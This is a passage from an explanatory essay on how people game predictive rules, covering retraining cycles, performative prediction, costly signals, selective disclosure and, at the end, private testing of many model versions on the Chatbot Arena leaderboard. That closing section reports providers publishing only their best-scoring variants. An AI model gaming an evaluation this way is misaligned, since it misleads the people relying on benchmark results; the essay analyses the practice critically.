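Full separation fails in Frankel and Kartik's main model because agents differ in two ways and the decision-maker sees only one number. In real cases the two traits are probably partly related. For example, wealthier students may have both better schooling and better test preparation. The committed rule's loss falls as the traits become more closely tied in this way. Information can also be lost when agents differ in only one trait if the scale is too short, as in the earlier exam example. Frankel and Kartik find that putting less weight on the cue also helps in a simple model of that case.

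### Why retraining can go in circles

A decision-maker who refits the rule to each new batch of data may never reach the retrained equilibrium. In the college example, refitting every year moves the weight from 1 to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and it approaches 0.68. But if the test is three times as manipulable, the weight moves from 1 to 0.10, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.89, and eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. When scores count for little, applicants do little to game them. The scores then look reliable, so the college gives them a heavy weight, and applicants start gaming them again.

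The alternation begins once *m* exceeds 2. With *m* = 3, the loss is about 5.24 in years when the college weights the test heavily and 0.76 in the others. The college would do better on average by ignoring the test, which gives a loss of 1. Committing to a weight of one third would give a loss of 0.56.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulate a more dramatic case with 10,000 people and three features. The first feature is by far the best predictor, with a weight of about 3, but has the lowest cost to change. Changing the other two costs two and four times as much. A random half of the people can change any feature at a tenth of the other half's cost.

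Ordinary regression has a loss of 0.25 on the training data, which is just the random noise in the label. When people respond to the rule, the loss rises to 4,198. Almost all of it comes from the people with low costs. Each of them moves the first feature by about 30 standard deviations, which makes the prediction about 90 too high and the squared error about 8,100. For everyone else, the prediction is only about 9 too high, so the constant in the rule can't correct both errors.

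Retraining shifts the weight to the other two features. The new rule fits the manipulated data well, with a loss of 1.90, but people then game those features instead, and the loss in use is 1,491. The next refit restores the original weights, and the loss returns to about 4,200. After 1,000 rounds the rule still alternates, with losses of about 8,400 and 1,100. Each rule would seem to work if it were checked only against the data used to fit it.

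Björkegren and colleagues also compute a committed rule, which they call "strategy-robust". It gives the first feature a weight of only 0.29 and the second 0.50. On the training data its loss is 7.27, about 29 times that of ordinary regression, so anyone choosing between the two on past data would reject it. In use its loss is 6.86, which is much lower than that of ordinary regression. But predicting the average label for everyone would give a loss of about 10, so the strategy-robust rule removes only about a third of the error of a rule that ignores all three features.

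Björkegren and colleagues chose the simulation's parameters to "illustrate a case where manipulation can have a large impact". The simulation doesn't limit how far a feature can move, whereas few real cues could move by 30 standard deviations. The strategy-robust rule also uses information about how manipulation costs vary across the population, though not about which person has which cost. They note that in other cases retraining converges, and pooling data from earlier rounds can dampen the swings. Even then, retraining may take several rounds and end with a worse rule than the strategy-robust one. They also tested their method on real people in Kenya.

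### Performative prediction

Manipulation is one of several ways a prediction can change the data. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A report that a road is clear may draw enough drivers to fill it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers all such cases with a framework that maps each rule to the data that would result from using it. Either the features or the labels may change.

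Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one possible forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

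Perdomo and colleagues call a retrained equilibrium *performatively stable*. They call an ideal committed rule *performatively optimal*, meaning that no other rule has a lower loss once the data have changed in response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, because no one can tell from the data such a rule produces that another rule would do better. They also distinguish lowering the loss by *learning*, which fits the current data better, from lowering it by *steering*, which moves the data to where prediction is easier. The college that lowers its weight to 0.59 accepts a worse fit to steer applicants away from gaming.

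Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges to a stable rule. Let *ε* be the most the data can change per unit change in the rule, and let *s* be the most the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the data. Let *c* be the loss's minimum curvature, a measure of how sharply it bends upward around the best fit. If *εs*/*c* is less than 1, each refit multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most that ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, ten refits reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original value. When the data respond only weakly to the rule, the stable and optimal rules are also close together, so retraining performs nearly as well as commitment.

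The college example behaves similarly. Near the equilibrium, each refit multiplies the gap by about −0.64 when *m* = 1 and by about −1.19 when *m* = 3. The minus sign means the weight overshoots each time. When *m* = 3, the overshoot grows until the weight settles into the alternation.

In a simulation based on credit records of 18,357 people, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but failed to settle when they responded strongly. A gentler method, which moves the rule one small step at a time, also settled when responses were weak. None of the settings met the theorem's condition for this method, so the guarantees are conservative for data like these. Every simulated applicant shifted the features by the same amount, so the features lost no information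 and the failures of retraining came from the refitting itself.

There may also be no stable rule. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the resulting data moves any prediction below one half to 1 and any other prediction to 0, so it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The optimal prediction is one half. Sudden jumps like this can arise when a decision-maker acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students with predicted scores below a cutoff get extra help and the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

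Even when a stable rule exists, it may be hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the ratio in the theorem is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable rule is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, a problem for which no fast algorithm is known. This holds even for squared loss and data that shift in proportion to the rule. The result describes the worst case for rules with many weights, and a college with one weight could find its equilibrium by simple search.

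Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by having the decision-maker pick at random among many rules instead of using a single one. The rules are all those produced by an algorithm that keeps updating its rule and, over time, does about as well as the best fixed rule would have done on the same data. They prove that this mixture is approximately stable however the population responds, even if its response jumps suddenly. For common kinds of loss, refitting to all past data, instead of only the latest batch, is one such algorithm. In the example with outcomes of 0 and 1, it brings the prediction close to one half. But the guarantee covers only stability, and a stable mixture can still be much less accurate than a single rule that the decision-maker commits to.

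*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that penalizing large predictions can also make retraining converge. In the simplest version, the average outcome for cases with given features is a fixed signal plus *b* times the current prediction. For instance, a video has some underlying quality, but people also watch it longer if the platform predicts they will and therefore promotes it. With *b* = 3, plain retraining triples the predictions' distance from its fixed point each round. With a suitable penalty, the distance shrinks by more than half each round, and the predictions end up proportional to the fixed signal, though on the wrong scale.

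Hardt's result doesn't directly cover muddling, because it allows the rule to change only how common each feature value is, while in the college example the rule changes what a given score indicates about an applicant. A penalty can still help. If the college adds 0.35 times the squared weight to its loss whenever it refits, retraining leads to the committed weight of 0.59. The college could commit to the penalty and keep refitting, which may be easier than justifying a fixed weight when the latest data fit a different one better. But to choose the right penalty, it would have to know how manipulable the test is and how much applicants differ in gaming ability.

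## Why do cues that are costly to change hold up better?

A lender who worries about gaming will usually prefer cues that borrowers find hard to change. This preference is sound, but it conflates three kinds of protection. Suppose that a better interest rate is worth $1,000 to a borrower. First, nobody would buy a house just to get that rate, so home ownership remains as informative as it was before the lender started using it. Second, a reliable tenant can get a good letter from a former landlord with one phone call, while an unreliable tenant might have to pay someone $3,000 to write one. Only reliable tenants will get the letter, so it is informative even though borrowers get it to please the lender. Third, if every borrower can raise their credit score by the same ten points, the lender can correct for this by subtracting ten from each score.

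Of the three examples, only the house has to be expensive for everybody. The letter costs a good borrower almost nothing, and the ten points could be free. Theories of costly cues differ in which of these protections they rely on.

### When the change costs more than it earns

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) uses *signal* for a characteristic that people can alter and *index* for one that they can't, such as age. He argues that many potential signals in loan markets, including home ownership, behave like indices because the costs of acquiring them "swamp the gains".

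A cue holds up if the cheapest way of acquiring it costs more than the loan terms are worth to the borrower who values them most, so the lender doesn't need to know what each borrower would pay. The whole change must cost that much, not each unit. One book costs only 0.1, but 21 books cost more than a place at the school is worth. This protection never applies if a prediction rises smoothly with a feature and the first small step costs almost nothing, which is why everyone with any gaming ability moves at least a little in Frankel and Kartik's model.

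The cost can also be a penalty, in which case the cue's reliability depends on enforcement. For example, anyone could fit a siren to a car to get through a traffic jam as the police do. If the fine is $5,000 and the police catch one impostor in ten, the expected fine is $500, but it falls to $50 if they catch one in a hundred.

### When the change is cheaper for those who have the quality

Spence's main model is of a job market in which an employer can't tell how productive applicants are until after hiring them. Suppose half produce 1 and the other half produce 2. Applicants can acquire education, which in this model doesn't affect what they produce. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money.

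The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 on education to raise their pay by 1, so they stay uneducated and earn 1. A more productive applicant spends only 0.75 for the same raise and is left with 1.25. Education therefore predicts productivity perfectly, and the pay scale is a retrained equilibrium with zero loss.

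Every educated applicant here is gaming, yet the gaming creates the information. Before the employer rewarded education, nobody had any, and it revealed nothing.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the applicants equally well. If a unit cost everyone 1, no requirement would sort them, because any requirement that attracted one group would attract the other. A difference in cost is necessary but may not be enough. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, neither would sort the applicants, because one unit would cost the less productive applicants no more than they gained, and three would cost the more productive ones 1.5 for a gain of 1. Education would also fail as a signal if it raised productivity a lot relative to its cost, because everyone would then get plenty of it.

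Applicants can be worse off even when education sorts them perfectly. An employer who ignored education would pay everyone the average productivity of 1.5, which is more than either group now keeps. If only a fifth of the applicants were in the more productive group, the average would be 1.2, and members of that group would prefer to prove themselves and keep 1.25. The education requirement is also partly arbitrary. Raising it from 1.1 units to 1.9 doesn't improve the sorting, but it raises what each more productive applicant spends from 0.55 to 0.95. Spence shows that men and women with identical abilities and costs could face these two different requirements. The more productive women would then spend 0.95 while equally productive men spent 0.55, and the employer's experience would be consistent with both requirements.

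A requirement can persist even when it reveals nothing about applicants. An employer might believe that applicants with less than 0.4 units of education all produce 1, and that those with at least 0.4 are a mixture who produce 1.5 on average. Everyone then gets 0.4 units, because doing so costs them at most 0.4 and raises their pay by 0.5. Since nobody applies with less, the employer never finds out that the belief about less educated applicants is wrong.

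In 2001 the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta applied the same logic to trust. People can't observe a stranger's honesty, so they judge it by signs such as a steady gaze. But a dishonest person who knows this can practice a steady gaze. Anyone deciding whether to trust a stranger must therefore also decide whether to trust the sign. Bacharach and Gambetta call someone who displays the sign without having the quality a *mimic*.

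A sign is fully reliable if being trusted is worth the trouble or risk of showing it for genuine people but not for mimics. A host who drinks first from a shared cup gives such a sign, since the sip is harmless if the wine is good but may kill the host if it is poisoned. Many signs keep out only some mimics. Suppose that every genuine passenger who hails a taxi shows a certain sign and that one robber in ten can imitate it. If 1% of the people hailing taxis are robbers, about one in 1,000 of those who show the sign is a robber. If 20% are robbers, it is one in 41. A sign that is good enough for a safe district may therefore be too weak for a dangerous one, where a driver may have to look for several signs that are hard to imitate together.

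*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) considers signs that people can't easily control, such as blushing. A blush may expose a lie, but people who are known to blush make attractive partners in deals that depend on trust. A conscience can therefore benefit its owner, even though it rules out some profitable cheating. Unlike Spence's applicants, blushers don't acquire the sign to win a particular deal. The sign works because honest people show it, or don't blush, without effort, while dishonest people would find the same behavior very hard to imitate.

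Even a sign that nobody can fake works only if people look for it. Say that an honest partner is worth 4 and a cheat nothing, and that anyone can give up 1 to check the signs and be sure of finding an honest partner. Checking then yields 3, and trusting at random yields, on average, 4 times the share of honest people. Once more than three quarters of people are honest, checking is no longer worthwhile, and cheats can do well again. A minority of cheats can therefore survive even when the sign can't be faked. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* cites Frank's later argument that natural selection favors more scrutiny the more harm it does to meet a cheat. By the same reasoning, it should favor more manipulation the more there is to gain by cheating. The resulting arms race may end in a standoff, or either scrutiny or manipulation may pull ahead.

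Biologists know a related idea as the *handicap principle*, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. Zahavi argued that peahens can trust a peacock's heavy tail as a sign of quality because it is a burden that makes escaping from predators harder. Critics reply that honesty requires a difference between strong and weak males in what the tail costs them or what they stand to gain, and that it doesn't require waste. Suppose that a mate is worth 10. If the tail costs every male 9, all of them grow it, so each wastes 9 and the tail reveals nothing. If it costs strong males nothing and weak males 11, only the strong grow it and nobody wastes anything. Alan Grafen's mathematical model of 1990, which persuaded many biologists that the principle was right, also assumes that a given ornament is less costly for better males.

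### When everyone moves equally far

The statistician in Hennessy and Goodhart's model can subtract the shift because costs are equal, and the school's threshold of 70 books also relies on equal costs. The feature doesn't have to be costly to change in either case, but the decision-maker has to know the shift or see enough new cases to measure it.

Subtracting the shift can recover only the information that the cue held before anyone changed it. The school's applicants owned different numbers of books to begin with. But in Spence's job market everyone starts with no education, so if education cost everyone the same, subtraction would leave every applicant at zero.

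In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, the economist Ian Ball proves a version of this result for any number of features. A retrained equilibrium loses no information if and only if gaming would add the same amount to every agent's prediction under the naive weights. Differences on single features could cancel out if people who were good at gaming one feature were bad at gaming another. Ball rules this out by assuming that these abilities are never negatively related, since some people are probably better at gaming in general. Under that assumption, the equilibrium loses no information only if each feature that helps the prediction is equally easy for everyone to change.

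A high cost does help when agents' costs differ, and in practice they are seldom equal. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1, and half of the agents can change it at a cost of ½ times the square of the shift. For the other half, the cost is twice as high. The two groups shift the feature by 1 and 0.5. The decision-maker can subtract the average shift of 0.75, which leaves every prediction 0.25 too high or too low. If both groups' costs are ten times higher, the shifts are 0.1 and 0.05, and the remaining error is 0.025. One group's cost is still twice the other's, but the squared error is a hundredth of what it was. So a high cost protects a cue even if all agents still shift it and the cost isn't lower for better agents. This is probably the most common reason why costly cues hold up better.

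### Weighing several cues

A decision-maker usually has several cues, some cheaper to change than others. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, an agent has a list of natural features *x* and a table (matrix) of costs *C*. Changing the features to *x*\* costs ½(*x*\* − *x*)′*C*(*x*\* − *x*). If *β* is the list of weights in the rule, the agent does best at

*x*\* = *x* + *C*⁻¹*β*.

When each feature has its own separate cost, the shift is the weight divided by the cost, as with a single feature.

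The matrix can also represent interactions between changes. For example, two features might each have a cost of 2, with an interaction term of 1 because raising both draws on the same time and so costs extra. If a rule gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second no weight, people raise the first by two thirds and lower the second by one third. If raising them together saves effort, with an interaction term of −1, people raise the second by a third. A feature can therefore shift even when the rule gives it no weight, so a decision-maker who later starts using it can't assume that its values are natural.

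The strategy-robust rule takes these shifts into account, but common methods for simplifying a rule don't. One such method, *LASSO*, is a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights, so that features adding little to the prediction drop out. Björkegren and colleagues simulated two features, one of which was the better predictor but much easier to manipulate. As they raised the penalty, LASSO dropped the feature that was harder to manipulate first and kept the one people would game.

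Many organizations instead use only the features that seem stable. Björkegren and colleagues object that this amounts to a "dogmatic prior", in which people can't change some features at all and can change the others without limit. In fact, people can change most behavior at some cost.

An example with two cues shows what is lost by leaving the cheap one out. Each cue equals the quality that a lender wants to predict, plus noise, plus gaming. The quality has a variance of 1. Cue A is precise, with a noise variance of 0.25, but its manipulability *m* is 3. Cue B is noisier, with a noise variance of 1, but has an *m* of only 0.3. Agents have a separate gaming ability for each cue, with a variance of 1, and all these quantities are independent. With weights *a* and *b*, and the constant again removing the average shift, the loss is

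(1 − *a* − *b*)² + 0.25*a*² + *b*² + 9*a*⁴ + 0.09*b*⁴.

The second and third terms are the loss from noise. The others correspond to the two terms of the one-cue formula.

| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.945 |
| Best rule with A alone | 0.32 | 0 | 0.582 |
| Best rule with B alone | 0 | 0.49 | 0.505 |
| Retrained equilibrium | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.347 |
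| Committed rule | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.333 |

Before anyone games the cues, A is clearly the better one, with a loss of 0.20 when used alone, against 0.50 for B. The naive rule therefore gives A four times the weight of B. Once people game the cues, the naive rule has a loss of almost 2, while ignoring both cues gives a loss of 1. Gaming of A accounts for 1.78 of the naive rule's loss.

Dropping A altogether reduces the loss a lot, but the committed rule's loss is about a third lower still. The benefit of a small weight on a cue is roughly proportional to the weight, while the loss from gaming grows with the weight's fourth power. Adding a weight of 0.1 on A to the best rule that uses only B reduces the loss from 0.51 to 0.42, of which gaming of A contributes only 0.0009. Even if A were ten times as manipulable, the best weight on it would be 0.06, and the loss would be 0.46. The lender should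 therefore give less weight to a cue that is easy to change, but not discard it.

Ball proves that every feature keeps a positive weight if the noise terms and gaming abilities are all independent. A weight can be negative if features share noise. In one of Ball's examples, two features are both positively related to quality, but the second gets a weight of −0.10 at the retrained equilibrium because subtracting it removes some of the shared noise. Doubling the variance of gaming ability on that second feature makes the predictions slightly more accurate, reducing the loss from 4.3167 to 4.3165.

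The argument for keeping an easily gamed cue also depends on the decision-maker having a fair idea of how easily it can be gamed. If the lender commits to weights of 0.26 and 0.37 and the manipulability of A turns out to be 7 instead of 3, the loss is 0.512, slightly worse than with B alone. People who leave out easily gamed cues may have this risk in mind, and they may be right to leave out a cue they know very little about.

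### How a score can replace a promise

The committed rule works only if the lender resists refitting it. Ball studies a way around this problem, in which an intermediary sees the features and gives the lender only a score. The model resembles the US credit market, where the company FICO supplies the dominant score. The lender can use the score however it likes, but it can't tell how much each feature contributed, so it can't shift weight from one to another.

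The lender can still stretch or shrink the whole score. If the intermediary used the committed weights from the example, lenders would learn that a one-point difference in score goes with a difference of 1.07 in quality. They would stretch the score by 7%, and borrowers would then game it more. The intermediary therefore has to choose weights that give lenders no reason to adjust the score. The best such weights are 0.27 for A and 0.40 for B, with a loss of 0.336. They achieve nearly four fifths of the gain from commitment without the lender having to commit.

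A lender who could see both cues after borrowers had responded to this score would prefer weights of 0.36 and 0.32. The score under-uses A to discourage gaming and over-uses B to keep the score correct on average. Ball shows that the best score under-uses a feature most when the feature is precise and people differ greatly in their ability to game it. A linear score based on a single feature gains nothing, because lenders can work out the feature from the score. Ball assumes a single intermediary and leaves open whether competing intermediaries could keep any of the gain.

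### When a costly cue becomes cheap

The cost of changing a cue protects it only relative to what people can gain by changing it. In the two-cue example, doubling the stakes doubles how far every agent moves each cue for a given weight, and raises the committed rule's loss from 0.33 to 0.46. If the lender resets the weights to 0.18 and 0.39, the loss falls only to 0.39. Ball proves that accuracy at the retrained equilibrium falls as the stakes rise whenever agents differ in their ability to game the features.

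Higher stakes need not lead to more mimicry if people also check the signs. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models mimics and their targets, and finds that mimicry can be quite rare even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide, provided that detection is moderately accurate. The amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on the mimics' preferences. Suppose that a check costs 1, has an even chance of exposing a mimic, and saves 20 when it does. Checking is worthwhile once more than one person in ten is a mimic. If mimicry becomes more rewarding, the targets check more often, and the share of mimics stays near a tenth. This no longer holds if mimicry is so rewarding that even constant checking wouldn't deter it.

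New technology can also make a cue easy to fake while the stakes stay the same. Bonatti (2015), in MIT lecture notes, uses a standard game in which a newcomer decides whether to challenge an incumbent who may be tough or weak. At first only tough incumbents drink beer, because weak ones dislike it too much to pretend. If beer becomes bearable enough for weak incumbents to drink it as a bluff, the newcomer can no longer learn anything from it. The newcomer then faces even odds that the incumbent is tough or weak, and challenges. Neither type now has a reason to drink beer, so the signal disappears instead of spreading to everyone.

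The effect of lower costs depends on whether the cue still costs one group more than the other. If a new technology cut the cost of education in Spence's example to a third for both groups, the less productive applicants could meet the requirement of 1.5 units at a cost of 0.5, and all of them would. The employer could restore the old outcome by requiring 4.5 units, which would cost each group what 1.5 units cost before. But if the technology made education equally cheap for everyone, no requirement would separate the two groups. Similarly, a familiar voice on the telephone was once good evidence of who was calling, because other people found it hard to imitate. Software can now clone a voice from a short recording, and asking the caller to speak for longer does little to make imitation harder for an impostor than speaking is for the real person.

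Finally, the people who can easily change a cue may not be the ones the decision-maker is looking for. Spence notes that the cost of a signal may fall with one kind of ability and not with another, so a characteristic can be a useful signal for only some jobs. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that manipulation may be less costly for clever people and for those whose time is worth less. Cleverness may matter much more for doing a job than for repaying a loan.

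Wealth can also lower the cost. Suppose a unit of education costs rich applicants 0.5 and poor applicants 1, regardless of productivity, and that 60% of the rich and 40% of the poor produce 2 while the rest produce 1. Rich applicants then produce 1.6 on average and poor ones 1.4. An employer pays 1.6 to anyone with 0.3 units of education and 1.4 to everyone else. Rich applicants spend 0.15 to gain 0.2, but poor ones would have to spend 0.3, so only the rich become educated. Educated workers are more productive on average, as the employer expected, but a productive poor applicant earns 1.4 while an unproductive rich one keeps 1.45 after paying for the education.

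## What if the agent chooses which observations are seen?

Even when a cue is hard to change, agents can mislead a decision-maker through selective disclosure, showing only their best results. How badly this misleads depends mostly on what the decision-maker knows about the results they withhold.

### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose every applicant to a college has taken the same test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Applicants may submit their score or withhold it, but they can't alter it. The college has to guess the score of anyone who submits nothing. If it guesses 50, the average, everyone who scored above 50 will submit. The rest then average 25, so the college lowers its guess to 25, and everyone above 25 submits. The guess falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only an applicant who scored 0 has nothing to gain by submitting.

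Economists call this *unravelling*. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) traces the argument to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The argument also works when an agent holds many results and can submit any number of them. An agent whose full record looks better than any part of it will submit everything, so the decision-maker can treat a shorter record as a sign that the withheld results are worse.

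The argument holds only if submitting is free, the college draws the right conclusion from silence, and the college knows that every applicant has a score. If submitting costs as much as five points are worth, applicants who scored below 10 stay silent, which does little harm. It is more serious if the college doesn't know who has a score. Say that half of the applicants never took the test and would have averaged 50 if they had. The college can't tell them from applicants who are hiding a low score, so its best guess for the whole silent group is about 41, and every applicant who scored below that hides the score. The college therefore underestimates the untested applicants by about nine points on average.

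If only 10% of applicants are untested, those who scored below 24 can still hide, and if 1% are untested, those below 9 can.

### Withheld features

US colleges commonly ask for a score on an admissions test, either the SAT or the ACT. An applicant who takes both and submits only the better score looks just like one who took a single test. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) point out that withholding is a problem only because some data are missing for innocent reasons. If none were, the college could reject everyone who left anything out.

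Suppose the college wants to accept applicants who took only the ACT and did well, but reject those who did well on the ACT and badly on the SAT. It can't do both, because the second group would stop mentioning the SAT. Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier *truthful* if leaving out a feature never turns a rejection into an acceptance. They show that the college loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers, since any other rule accepts the same people as some truthful one once applicants have responded. Every truthful classifier is equivalent to a set of separate routes to acceptance. Each route requires certain features, and an applicant who passes any route is accepted.

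One of their methods changes logistic regression so that leaving out a feature can never raise an applicant's score. It counts a missing feature as zero, requires all feature values to be zero or higher, and forbids negative weights. If a high value should lower the score, as with unpaid debts, the method can use an inverted copy of the feature or split it into ranges.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested this on credit records from four countries, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. They deleted 20% of the values at random to simulate data missing for non-strategic reasons, then let simulated applicants withhold values when doing so helped them. The ordinary version of logistic regression filled each gap with the feature's average or most common value. The accuracies below are for models using all available features, with numerical ones split into ranges.

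| Credit records | Ordinary, nothing withheld | Ordinary, with withholding | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

Filling a gap with the average makes the same mistake as the college that guesses 50, because anyone whose true value is worse than average gains by hiding it. The truthful version loses at most three percentage points when everyone discloses their values, and it avoids losses of 9 to 28 points when people withhold them. But with only four features, the ordinary method did about as well as the researchers' most consistent truthful method when values were withheld in the Australian and Polish records, because the values it filled in happened to count against the applicant.

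These simulated applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly, and the training records contain no strategic gaps, so the losses for ordinary methods are probably near the upper end of what a lender would see. The truthful methods can also reject safe borrowers, such as an immigrant without a credit history who applies for a card. Krishnaswamy and colleagues think that some of these rejections are inevitable, because if a person who provided no information could be approved, everyone could be approved by withholding everything.

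### The best of ten

Test scores also depend on luck, and an applicant who can retake a test can submit the luckiest result. Suppose a score is the applicant's quality plus luck, each following a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Luck averages 0 in a single score but about 1.54 in the best of ten. If the college knows everyone had ten tries and submitted the best, it can subtract 1.54 from each score.

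The best of ten scores is then a better guide to quality than a single score. Luck has a variance of 1 in a single score but only 0.34 in the best of ten, because nearly everyone gets a very lucky result in ten tries and few get an extremely lucky one.

Now suppose that half of the applicants had one try and half had ten, and that the college can't tell which. An applicant of average quality with ten tries looks like an excellent applicant with one. The college can subtract the average boost of 0.77 from every score, but this leaves applicants with one try 0.77 too low and those with ten 0.77 too high. Differences in the number of tries make the score less informative about quality, as differences in gaming ability did in Frankel and Kartik's model, even though nobody has altered anything.

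The losses below are average squared errors of the best rule that multiplies the score by a weight and adds a constant. Predicting the average for everyone would give a loss of 1.

| Tries | What the college sees | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has one | That score | 0.50 |
| Everyone has ten | The best score | 0.26 |
| Half have one, half ten | The best score only | 0.56 |
| Half have one, half ten | One score picked at random | 0.50 |
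| Half have one, half ten | The best score and the number of tries | 0.38 |
| Half have one, half ten | Every score | 0.30 |

Selection therefore makes the college worse off only when it doesn't know the number of tries and that number varies a lot. If half the applicants had eight tries and half had ten, the loss from seeing only the best score would be 0.27, almost as low as if everyone had ten.

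### When selection helps the decision-maker

Di Tillio and colleagues asked when the best of several results is more informative than one picked at random, for a decision-maker who knows how many there were. The answer depends on how luck, the random part of each result, is distributed. If it follows a normal distribution, more tries always help. More tries always hurt if it follows an exponential distribution, which is never negative and has a longer upper tail. The variance of the luck then rises from 1 in a single result to 1.55 in the best of ten, because the top results are spread far apart. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases. Extra tries then shift the distribution of luck in the best result upward without changing its shape, so the result is equally informative.

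Showing a decision-maker only the highest result and showing only the lowest can't both be worse than showing a random one. If a fair coin toss determines whether the decision-maker sees the higher or lower of two randomly drawn results, a decision-maker who can't see the coin is in effect looking at one random result. Seeing the coin can't make the decision worse, so at least one of the two kinds of selection must be no worse than showing a random result. If the noise is symmetric, as in a normal distribution, neither kind can be harmful in every case.

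Some examiners already let candidates choose what they are tested on. In the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers, candidates draw two subjects and speak on the one they prefer. By the same theorem, whether this choice improves the examination depends on how performance varies from subject to subject.

A decision-maker might even want to prevent unravelling. Reading evidence takes time, and an agent who can submit everything may submit a great deal. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if each try takes the agent little enough effort and luck is normally distributed, a decision-maker does better by committing to read a single result. The agent then makes many tries to find a good one, and the decision-maker gets much of the benefit without reading them all. This works because the decision-maker correctly predicts how many tries the agent will make. An earlier draft, *Strategic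 Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018), says that uncertainty about that number tends to hurt the decision-maker, though a selected result can still be better than a random one.

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, study a decision-maker who can set conditions on what the agent submits. In their example, a professor wants a department to interview a candidate with 50 papers, and the head of department has time to read only one, which the professor chooses. Suppose excellent papers make up 5% of a good candidate's work and 0.5% of a weak one's. The professor can then find an excellent paper for 92% of good candidates and 22% of weak ones. A paper picked at random would be excellent for only 5% of good candidates, so the professor's choice helps the head identify them.

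If candidates choose which paper to submit, the paper may do little to distinguish good candidates from weak ones. For example, assume each candidate has about 50 papers, and that 95% of a good candidate's papers are excellent, compared with 5% of a weak candidate's. Judging candidates by a randomly chosen paper would classify them correctly 95% of the time. But when candidates choose, almost every good candidate has an excellent paper to submit, and so do 92% of the weak ones.

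Zhang and colleagues propose adding an irrelevant condition as a remedy. The head of department might accept only an excellent paper that also has some feature found in one paper in 20, such as a particular combination of letters at a given place in the text. A good candidate has 47 or 48 excellent papers, so the chance that at least one qualifies is just over 90%. For a weak candidate, who has two or three, the chance is 12%. The head has to choose the condition after the papers are written, so that nobody can write papers to fit it.

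The condition works by reducing the number of papers the professor can choose from, so the head still needs a rough idea of how many there are. A weak candidate with 1,000 papers would pass about as often as a good one with 50.

When the agent submits a single observation, the best rule accepts it if it is sufficiently more common among good candidates than among bad ones. When the agent submits several, judging each one separately can fail. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a good candidate produces two kinds of sample equally often. One type of bad candidate produces the first kind 99% of the time, and another type produces the second kind 99% of the time. From ten samples, a good candidate can almost always show one of each kind, while either type of bad candidate can do so less than 10% of the time.

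### A leaderboard for AI models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns these votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

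They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private tests by academic laboratories. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena also said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

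In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company gained about 50 points by choosing the best score from 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper mentions a gain of about 100 points from only ten. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and the arithmetic supports this objection. The best of 20 normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27, while a gain of 100 points from ten versions implies one of about 65.

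Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible if the versions differ only by luck. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard deviation of about six points from chance alone, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

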